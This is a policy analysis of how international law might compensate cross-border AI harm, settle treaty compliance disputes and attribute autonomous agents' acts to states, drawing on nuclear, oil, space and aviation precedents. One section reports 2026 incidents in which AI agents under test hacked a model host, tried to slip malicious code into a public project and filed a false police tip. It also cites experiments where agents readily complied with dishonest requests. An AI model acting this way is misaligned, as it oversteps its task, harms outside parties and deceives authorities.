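A government can also make a claim against another government. Under international law, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent such harm, a duty known as due diligence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court awarded Britain about £844,000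 in 1949, but Albania did not pay until the 1990s.

A government that took reasonable care owes nothing under this rule, however great the damage. An AI agent may do its damage in minutes, before the government of the country hosting the servers knows it exists, whereas mines stay in place long enough for a coastguard to notice them. Governments have not agreed on what reasonable care means for a frontier model. They also disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace, and a UN expert group listed it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. If a government had deployed the agent itself, the claim would depend on whether the agent's acts counted as the state's own.

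The UN's International Law Commission recommended in 2006 that states ensure prompt compensation for cross-border harm from hazardous activities, without requiring proof of fault. Its principles are not binding, and they cover only activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences", a phrase that fits a chemical plant much better than software.

### The space treaty and Cosmos 954

Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government doesn't have to prove fault. Compensation has no upper limit. If several states took part in a launch, the victim's government can claim the whole amount from any of them.

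The victim's government normally has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If negotiations don't settle the claim within another year, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory on 24 January 1978. The Soviet Union had given no warning. Debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million, according to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

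Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, Canada left out the staff and equipment it would have had to pay for anyway, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability. That was about half the claim and about 21% of what Canada had spent.

Canada had an easier case than a victim of AI harm might have. The Soviet Union had notified the UN of the launch, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. An AI system might leave no comparable evidence of its origin. The convention also limits "damage" to death, injury, ill health and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris on its land was damage to property. A bank that could not trade for a week because of an AI agent would find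 it harder to argue that its property had been damaged.

An AI treaty on this model would make the developer's home state pay first and leave it to recover the money from the company. Victims would not have to find a solvent defendant abroad. Having to pay would give governments a strong reason to regulate, but it would probably also lead the United States and China to refuse unlimited liability for private companies.

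### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear conventions put the duty to pay on companies. The IAEA lists the principles they share:

- strict liability, which means that the plant's operator must pay whether or not anyone was at fault
- exclusive liability, also called channelling: victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident
- a minimum amount of liability, with insurance or other financial security to cover it
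- a time limit for claims
- equal treatment of victims, with the courts of a single country hearing all the cases

Channelling liability to the operator saves victims from having to work out whom to sue and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy, but it is less fair to the operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* recounts that Germany and Austria contested the idea when governments drafted the Paris Convention of 1960, because a supplier whose negligence caused an accident could escape responsibility.

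Under the Paris Convention and the Brussels convention that supplements it, which both mainly cover western Europe, a nuclear operator is normally liable for at least €700 million. Public funds from the operator's country then raise the total to €1.2 billion, and a fund to which all the Brussels members contribute adds €300 million. These amounts have applied since January 2022 and were still current in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Countries can go further, as Germany does by setting no limit on liability and requiring nuclear power plants to have cover for €2.5 billion.

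A separate worldwide convention, in force since 2015, requires 300 million special drawing rights (SDR) in compensation to be available at national level. The SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, was worth about $1.33 in March 2025. A shared fund adds SDR 117.9 million, half of it reserved for victims outside the country where the plant stands. Countries with nuclear power provide more than 90% of the contributions, in proportion to their nuclear capacity. The convention still had only 12 member countries in April 2026, according to the UK government (2026).

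Treaties help only victims whose countries have joined. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability conventions when Chernobyl exploded. It paid other countries nothing, and West Germany compensated its own farmers.

### Oil spills

The oil regime adds something that an AI treaty could use, a fund financed by the industry's customers. As IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) explains, compensation for a tanker spill has three tiers:

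1. The shipowner has strict liability up to a limit that rises with the ship's size, from SDR 4.51 million to SDR 89.77 million. Owners of all but small cargoes must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.
2. The 1992 Fund raises the total to SDR 203 million. It also pays if the owner is bankrupt or has a valid defence, such as a grave natural disaster.
3. An optional Supplementary Fund raises the total to SDR 750 million for damage in the countries that have joined it.

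Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay for both funds. The 1992 Fund keeps little money in reserve and charges them more after a major spill. Its largest levy for 2024, following a spill in Singapore, was £30 million, or about two pence per tonne.

The funds can handle large numbers of claims. They settled some 34,000 after the tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). But the limits on what the funds pay can still leave victims well short of full compensation. When the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the 1992 Fund at first paid only 15% of each accepted claim because it expected total claims to exceed its limit.

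At the end of 2025, the 1992 Fund had 123 members and the Supplementary Fund had 34. Of the two countries whose companies an AI fund would need most, the United States was only an observer, and China belonged to the 1992 Fund only for Hong Kong.

### A loss of $50 billion in twenty countries

Suppose a faulty AI agent disables hospitals, ports and payment systems in twenty countries and causes $2.5 billion of damage in each. Suppose also that all twenty have joined an AI treaty that copies one of the existing limits, and that they share the money equally. The table adds the American nuclear scheme, a national law, for comparison.

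| Limit copied | Maximum for one incident | Share of the loss | Amount per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 oil fund | SDR 203 million ($270 million) | 0.5% | $13 million |
| Worldwide nuclear convention | SDR 417.9 million ($555 million) | 1.1% | $28 million |
| Supplementary oil fund | SDR 750 million ($997 million) | 2.0% | $50 million |
| Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions | €1.5 billion ($1.7 billion) | 3.4% | $85 million |
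| US nuclear scheme | About $15.5 billion | 31% | $775 million |

The SDR figures use the March 2025 exchange rate, and the euro figure uses the December 2021 rate. A hospital that lost $10 million would receive about $338,000 under the Paris and Brussels limits and $54,000 from a copy of the 1992 oil fund.

The American scheme pays much more because it draws on the whole industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries about $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, the operators of the country's roughly 95 reactors must pay up to $158 million per reactor, according to the NRC. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

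An AI fund could raise more than the oil funds do. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a charge of about $2,500 per chip would raise the full $50 billion. That is roughly 8% of the price of an H100, and owners could pay it over several years. A chip registry set up to verify training limits would also show whom to bill. If the United States and China stayed out, though, most of the chips would probably not be charged.

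### Proposals for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the most specific proposal. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance.

Trout gives several reasons for compulsory insurance. A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and the developers who move fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes developers pay now for a remote, uncertain loss. Insurers of rare disasters also have reason to inspect their customers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do.

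The nuclear industry also polices itself, because an accident at one plant hurts every operator. In one case that Trout cites, the industry's own inspection body took its ignored warnings to a utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's chief executive was dismissed as a result.

A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), deals with losses that no insurer would take on. It proposes that governments charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts. The survey would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which rewards honesty as long as most other respondents are honest too. The fees would help fund safety research. Both papers describe national schemes, and neither discusses victims abroad.

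Later work also deals mostly with national schemes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests an AI version of Price-Anderson. Insurers would pay first, then the industry, then the government, which could demand security measures in return.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* goes furthest in discussing international compensation. According to the paper, an effective system would probably combine strict liability, liability channelling, pooled compensation funds and risk-sharing between countries, but it deliberately proposes no specific institution. One precedent it cites is the vaccine injury scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners ran during the Covid-19 pandemic. People in poorer countries could apply for payment without suing a manufacturer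 or proving fault, even where local courts barely functioned.

How scholars sort this literature may help explain why so little of it is international. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz sorts the works by problem area and places nuclear liability, with Trout as the example, under domestic safety regulation. That fits Trout's main source, an American statute, but outside the United States, nuclear liability rests largely on treaties. Hatz's part on international institutions covers the IAEA's inspections but not the conventions under which foreign victims can claim compensation.

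### Unknown causes and missing operators

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove what caused their loss. A hospital may be unable to tell whether its computers failed because of an AI agent, a human hacker or a bad software update. The oil funds likewise refuse claimants who cannot show that the oil came from a tanker.

A treaty could make it easier for victims to prove which system harmed them by requiring developers and cloud companies to keep activity logs. If a company had deleted its logs, the court would presume that its system was the cause. This would work for services that run on a company's own servers. However, a defendant abroad could ignore the court's order unless its own government enforced it.

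Compensation is harder to arrange for harm caused by open-weight models, because the person running a copy may be anonymous and may have removed its safeguards. Trout's rule, read literally, would make the original developer pay. That would protect victims but might end open publication of capable models, including by small companies that could never pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes finding the right party to charge in such a fragmented industry as nearly infeasible.

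A fund can compensate victims even when the party responsible is unidentified or uninsured. British drivers, through their insurers, finance one for people hurt by uninsured or untraced motorists. The 1992 oil fund has raised £10 million for claims from the Gulfstream, a vessel that capsized off Tobago in 2024 and whose ownership and insurance were unclear. An AI fund could pay once experts had established that some AI system caused the harm, then try to recover the money from whoever ran it. Honest companies would be paying for other people's crimes, as honest drivers do, but otherwise a victim such as a hospital would bear the loss.

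### Caps and losses too large to pay

A cap means that the public bears any loss above it, so developers have less reason to be careful. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay. If a developer has assets of $10 billion, victims of the $50 billion disaster could recover at most 20% of their losses from it, even without a cap. Compulsory insurance for more than the developer's assets would leave them better off. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which raising the cap would probably not make developers more careful.

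This reply works only if the cap is higher than what the developer could pay by itself. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. For a company of that size, a cap of €700 million would deny victims compensation that the company could afford to pay. An AI treaty should therefore copy the structure of the nuclear conventions but set higher caps.

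*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring a risk, which is an argument for having some cap. Even with a cap, it would take time to build up enough insurance for a $50 billion guarantee. Britain's nuclear insurance pool took 17 years to grow from about €200 million to €1.2 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). AI insurers may move faster, but in the early years most of the guarantee would have to come from the developers themselves or from governments.

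*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that government compensation can create "charity hazard", where companies take too little care because they expect a rescue. This would arise if an AI disaster were large enough to force the government to act and the industry seemed too important to let fail. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help, so they should at least charge companies for it in advance. The fee would have to depend on how dangerous the work was. The old nuclear indemnity fees were based on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the operator's fee.

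Some losses are too large for any of these schemes to cover. A pandemic caused by an AI system that killed tens of millions of people would overwhelm even the governments behind the fund, and Trout accepts that nobody could pay for an existential disaster. Fees on dangerous training runs could still discourage some of those runs. When a fund could cover only part of the losses, the equal shares in the example would give a port operator the same percentage of its losses as an injured patient. A treaty could instead set priorities in advance, for example by paying for medical care and lost homes before companies' lost profits.

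## Who would settle disputes about compliance?

A council of governments would probably settle most disputes about compliance, by voting or by negotiating. If the accused were the United States or China, perhaps nobody would. The World Trade Organization (WTO) came closest to having a real court for governments, but one member has kept the WTO's appeals body out of action since 2019. Proposals for AI range from an arbitration board, which companies could use, to a draft treaty under which the two strongest members would judge each other.

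### Facts, meaning and response

Suppose a treaty requires approval for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Inspectors establish that a developer trained one model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then used that model's answers to train a second with another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A rival government calls this a single unapproved run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and stops the chip exports it had promised under the treaty. The developer's government replies that there were two runs, each within the limit.

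Governments in this position can disagree about three things:

- the facts: what the chips computed
- the meaning of the treaty: whether "training run" covers both stages together
- the response: whether the rival may stop its exports

The meaning of "training run" depends on the treaty's wording and purpose, and on what its members have accepted before. Better measurement would not settle it, because both governments already accept the same numbers. In response to a breach, a government may normally suspend its own obligations only if the other side has actually broken the rules, and only in proportion to the harm. If no breach occurred, the suspension is itself unlawful.

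North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how long a dispute about a treaty's meaning can last. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day's notice to withdraw. Nobody disputes the dates, but no court has ruled on the withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate.

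States can also disagree about how to respond to a violation, as they did over Iran. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The Board's finding did not determine whether the attack was lawful, and the Board had no authority to decide that question.

### Who decides at existing institutions

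At the IAEA, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, which votes on whether the country has complied. If the Board finds a breach, it tells the country to correct it and reports the case to the Security Council. Iran's secret sites came to light in August 2002, but the Board did not find a breach until September 2005, with 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. The Board took another five months to report the case to the Council.

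Under the IAEA's Statute, disputes about its interpretation go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if negotiation fails. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a country take disputes to three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. But the arbitrators may not review the most serious accusation, which is a finding by the Board that the agency cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material.

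The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster way to test a suspicion. A member can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or demand a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspectors report the facts and how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection, so an innocent government can also benefit from the process.

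The ICAO Council also acts as a court. Its 36 member governments can decide disputes about the aviation convention, but governments involved in a dispute may not vote on it. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ. Most voters are diplomats acting on instructions. Judge Gevorgian (2020), then the ICJ's Russian member, warned in a declaration on an earlier ICAO case that each participant was likely to have "its own political agenda".

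WTO disputes go to a panel, usually of three independent experts. The panel's report becomes binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask to retaliate with trade restrictions, and arbitrators can limit the amount.

| Institution | Who finds the facts | Who decides whether there was a breach | Who controls the response |
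|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors | Board of Governors | Board, then the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors | Executive Council | Conference of all members; serious cases go to the UN |
| ICAO | Council, from the parties' evidence | Council, with appeal to the ICJ | Assembly can suspend voting rights |
| WTO | Panel | Panel, with appeal to the Appellate Body | Members, within limits that arbitrators set |

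### The case of Flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. Almost 11 years passed before ICAO ruled on whether Russia had broken the aviation convention, and that ruling is under appeal.

| Date | Event | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Russia vetoes a Security Council proposal for a special tribunal | 1 year |
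| May 2018 | Australia and the Netherlands hold Russia responsible | 3 years 10 months |
| March 2022 | They bring a case before the ICAO Council | 7 years 8 months |
| March 2023 | The Council confirms that it can hear the case | 8 years 8 months |
| 12 May 2025 | The Council votes against Russia | 10 years 10 months |
| 30 June 2025 | The Council issues its decision with reasons | 10 years 11 months |
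| 18 September 2025 | Russia appeals to the ICJ | 11 years 2 months |

Most of the delay came before the case began, while investigators gathered evidence and the three governments tried to negotiate. The Council took a little over three years from application to vote. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, but the Council continued without it. According to the UK Government, a clear majority of the Council's members found that Russia had used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight, which Article 3 bis of the convention forbids. It was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute.

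Russia's main argument on appeal is that the convention does not apply to armed conflict, so the Council had no authority to hear the case. It relies on Article 89, under which the convention does not affect governments' "freedom of action" in case of war. Because this argument concerns the meaning of the treaty, Russia could win even if the court accepted every factual finding. Its fallback arguments concern the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the Council's powers, according to the American Society of International Law.

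*Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) argues that a government that starts a war of aggression should not be able to use that war to escape a treaty. But Pezzano admits that this would be hard to apply to the downing of MH17, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An AI treaty with an exemption for war or national security would invite the same kind of argument. A government accused of a secret training run could claim that the exemption covered it, and a tribunal would have to rule on that claim before examining any training logs.

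Under the convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind, so Russia has gained time whatever the outcome. The ICJ's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2020), an earlier appeal against a Council decision, lasted two years, from July 2018 to July 2020. At that pace, the court would rule on MH17 in about September 2027.

In that earlier case, four Arab governments had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft and defended this as a lawful response to Qatar's conduct, which they said included support for terrorism. The ICJ held that the Council could hear the case even though this defence went beyond aviation. The dispute ended politically in January 2021, before the Council had decided who was right.

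### How one member disabled the WTO's appeals body

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Every WTO member had to consent to new appointments. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017, complaining that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted. By 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had only one member left, whose term ended a year later.

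The WTO's Appellate Body now has no members, partly because of the United States. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the case by appealing, since the WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. In December 2022, panels rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed the next month.

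The EU, China and others created a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body in 2020, under which participants agree to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. More than 50 WTO members have joined, but the United States has not. Most WTO members have also asked to restart appointments to the Appellate Body, and by mid-2025 the United States had refused more than 80 times.

An AI treaty could avoid this problem fairly easily. Members could elect judges by majority vote and keep them in office until their successors arrived. The treaty could also make a first ruling final if no appeals body could hear the case within, say, 60 days. These rules would stop a member from disabling the tribunal while still enjoying the treaty's benefits, though a powerful country could still leave or ignore a judgment.

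### How common are dispute clauses?

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that about half have a clause on disputes. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements had one, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. Some clauses only encourage friendly negotiation, while others require a binding judgment. Of the agreements with formal procedures, 80% also encouraged informal settlement, and more than half of these set time limits.

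*If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos 2007) finds that dispute resolution clauses are more common where governments face uncertainty, have an incentive to cheat, or may later regret a promise that looked sensible when they made it. A limit on AI training would have all three problems. Members could not be sure what their rivals were doing, each could gain from a secret training run, and a government that fell behind might regret having joined.

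A treaty can also leave out a dispute clause because it doesn't need one. A scientific panel that only publishes reports gives governments few obligations to break. Ho and colleagues could therefore reasonably leave disputes out of their description of the Commission on Frontier AI. They could not reasonably do so for their Advanced AI Governance Organization, because a government that was refused a certificate would want to contest the decision.

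### What the AI proposals provide

Of the proposals in LawAI's review, only Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's plan for a multilateral AI initiative includes an arbitration board. A secretariat would issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, a name borrowed from Interpol's alerts for wanted people. The board, for which the plan cites the WTO's system as a model, would hear complaints from member states and from developers contesting a notice. A shorter version, in Gutierrez's *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency* (2024), would let the initiative deputise public institutions and private organisations to enforce its decisions. It does not mention the arbitration board, although a company might need one even more if a private body enforced the rules.

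Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser, prefers a court like the one under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable*, he points out that governments agreed on binding rules and a court for the oceans when much of the deep sea was still unexplored. This suggests that governments can agree on rules despite uncertainty, but the comparison is less encouraging about whether great powers would accept them. The United States never joined the convention, and China joined but refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award.

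The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues has a dispute procedure but no court:

1. A member notifies the country it suspects, the director-general and the Executive Council.
2. The suspected country acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
3. If doubts remain, the member can ask the Council to decide or to order a challenge inspection.
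4. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, the step most likely to take time. The Council's consensus rule would also let either the United States or China block any ruling against itself.

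The draft bases its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. An inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, while one under the draft needs everyone on the Council to agree. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, by inspectors both sides had approved. The draft could safely adopt the Convention's rule, since this cap would limit how often a hostile government could use inspections to harass a rival.

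The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves more to its members, who are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of the parties. A member cannot take another to court over the convention unless both agree. That may be enough for general duties on human rights and transparency, but it would be weak protection for a government that suspected a rival of a secret training run.

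### Interim rulings

A training run of 100 days would be over long before any of these bodies issued a final judgment. But courts can quickly issue interim orders, which tell the parties what to do until the case is decided. In October 2013 the Netherlands asked the law-of-the-sea tribunal to order Russia to free the Arctic Sunrise, a Greenpeace ship it had seized, and the ship's crew. The tribunal ordered their release on bail 32 days later. Russia boycotted the hearing but let the foreign crew members leave under an amnesty by the end of the year, and released the ship the following summer. In March 2022 the ICJ took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

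An interim order on AI could be more modest. A standing panel of three judges might have 72 hours to decide whether the developer must pause the run and preserve its logs for 14 days. The judges would need only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and their order would not prejudge whether anyone had broken the treaty. At $2 per chip-hour, a two-week pause for 29,000 chips would cost about $20 million. The treaty could require a government that brought a baseless complaint to pay that cost, which would discourage governments from using complaints to delay a competitor.

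### Should companies be able to bring cases?

A company can normally challenge an international decision only if its government takes up the case. That doesn't help if the government is unwilling or secretly wants the company to lose. A developer named in a red notice could lose customers around the world within a day, so it has a good claim to a hearing.

There are precedents for letting companies and individuals bring complaints themselves. Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims directly against governments, and Koremenos (2009) notes in *The Continent of International Law* that these treaties account for most of the cases where economic agreements give individuals a role. The law-of-the-sea tribunal has a chamber that can hear mining companies in disputes about the international seabed. People named in Interpol's notices can ask an independent commission to delete the notices.

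But rich companies can use such rights to obstruct regulation. In 2011 Philip Morris Asia used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packets. The arbitrators dismissed the case as an abuse of process, but only after four years. Australia spent about A$24 million on its defence and recovered roughly half.

The best compromise is probably to give companies a narrow right to contest findings about their own systems. They could ask a tribunal to correct or withdraw a finding, but they could not claim damages for lost profits or challenge the treaty's general limits. The tribunal would have to decide within a few weeks, and any safety order would stay in force until it did.

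Companies could also be defendants. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which it treats as the leading example of international enforcement against parties other than states. That court tries only individuals, so a court modeled on it would try a developer's executives, not the company. The United States and China have also not joined the court. National courts would therefore have to hear most of these cases.

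### Would the great powers accept only negotiation?

There is a strong case that powerful states would not let a court judge their compliance. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States refused to comply. American and Soviet arms treaties had no judges, only commissions in which both sides discussed complaints. This sometimes worked, though slowly. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. But when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, talks failed, and the treaty ended five years later.

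In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman gives a reason why compulsory dispute clauses are the exception even among less powerful countries. The clauses make members more likely to comply, but when a member breaks the rules anyway, they leave the parties jointly worse off. Governments negotiating an agreement have to weigh the added credibility against that loss.

Other evidence suggests that powerful countries do not oppose judges in principle. In Koremenos's data, agreements that included a superpower were no less likely than others to delegate tasks to outside bodies, and they most often delegated dispute settlement. The United States and China both accepted compulsory panels when they joined the WTO. However, few of the agreements in the sample deal with anything as sensitive as a limit on frontier AI. A ruling on steel tariffs costs a country money, but its government might see a ruling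 on its best AI system as a threat to national survival.

Governments could use different procedures for different disputes. Judges could settle disputes about certification, trade restrictions and notices about companies, where a wrong decision would do limited damage. The United States and China would probably insist on negotiating disputes about the main limit on training.

Even then, they could ask independent lawyers for a public, non-binding opinion on what the treaty means, due within 30 days. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. That incentive would be much stronger if other countries had an impartial opinion on whether two training stages counted as one run, instead of having to choose between Washington's view and Beijing's.

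## How would international rules apply to AI systems that act on their own?

International law has no separate rules for AI agents. It treats what an agent does as the conduct of a person, a company or a government, or else as an accident. This works fairly well when a government runs the agent, but badly when a private company's agent does something abroad that nobody ordered, because the company's home state is usually not responsible for the act.

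The institutional models in the typologies cover licensing developers, inspecting data centres and sharing access to technology, so they treat AI as an object that states and companies make and own. That approach is enough for limiting training. But an AI agent may enter a foreign website or send a message without any employee choosing to do so, and a rule that binds only states and companies needs a way to connect that act to one of them, a link lawyers call attribution.

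### What agents did in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the agent (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

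A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but nobody had told them to target outsiders. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

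In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

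All these agents were in testing or internal use, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often commercial agents misbehave. They are still a problem for lawyers, because many legal rules depend on what somebody ordered, knew or intended, and the staff had only set the agents a task.

### A customs system stops working

Suppose a shipping company in country A uses an AI agent to get its containers through customs faster. Nobody tells the agent to interfere with foreign computers, but it changes data in country B's customs system, and B's ports stop for two days.

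B would start from the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments accept most of them as a statement of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. B has to show that the disruption counts as A's own conduct and that it broke an obligation A owed to B. The first requirement depends on who was behind the agent.

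| Change to the facts | Rule | Is the disruption A's own act? |
|---|---|---|
| A's customs ministry runs the agent | State organs (Article 4) | Yes, even if the agent went beyond its instructions |
| A law gives the company official customs powers | Delegated authority (Article 5) | Yes, if the agent was doing official work at the time |
| A's intelligence service hires the company | Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Only if the service ordered the disruption or controlled that operation |
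| The company acts for itself, and A's government then embraces the result | Later adoption (Article 11) | Yes, as far as the government makes the disruption its own |
| The company acts for itself, and A's government condemns the result | None | No |

The first row is the simplest. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) both apply Article 4 to agents that armed forces deploy, and conclude that it makes no difference who or what carried out the individual action. Another article in the same set makes a state responsible for the actions of officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders.

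The Commission's commentary, however, assumes that an act of a state involves some action or omission by a human being. For an agent, the human action would be the decision to deploy it, and A could argue that its officials had decided to speed up some paperwork, not to close B's ports. That defence should fail, because otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by supervising its agents less. A would also struggle to plead force majeure, the excuse for events beyond a state's control, because a state cannot use that excuse for an event whose risk it has accepted.

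Delegated authority is difficult to establish when the same agent does two jobs. If the company clears other firms' goods on A's behalf and also ships its own, B would need the agent's logs, which would be in A, to tell which job the agent was doing when it changed the data.

Article 8 is the hardest for B to satisfy. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ required "effective control" of the particular operation. The United States had helped finance, organise and equip the Contra rebels, select their targets and plan their operations, but this did not meet the test. An international criminal tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the Commission's commentary follows the ICJ.

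An intelligence service could exploit the strict test by giving the company's agent a vague goal, such as weakening B's position in a trade dispute, and leaving the method open. Experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite suggest this would work. People often found ways to get dishonest behaviour from AI agents without asking for it outright, and when they did ask, machines complied much more often than humans did.

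The main precedent for later adoption is the ICJ's ruling on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The court did not treat the students' initial attack as Iran's act, but it attributed the occupation to Iran once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. A's government would be in a similar position if it claimed credit for the closed ports and kept the agent running. Saying only that B had deserved it would not be enough.

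The last row probably describes the most common situation, which resembles the OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026. In this situation, A owes B only the duty of reasonable care that also limits victims' claims for compensation.

### Attribution is not enough

The AISI incident shows why B also has to prove a breach. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) places the institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of the British state. The institute's decision to run the agents would count as Britain's conduct, and very probably so would what the agents then did.

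It is much less clear that Britain broke an international rule. The most serious attempts failed, and governments disagree about whether a minor intrusion into computers abroad violates another country's sovereignty. Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty prohibited cyber operations short of intervention. France has taken the opposite view. B would have a better case over its ports, because customs is a government function and the disruption was serious. Even so, the ban on intervention covers coercion, and an agent's mistake is not coercion.

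A treaty could remove much of this uncertainty by making states responsible for private agents. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision". A similar article on AI would change the answer for the customs case, in the last row of the table, to a clear yes.

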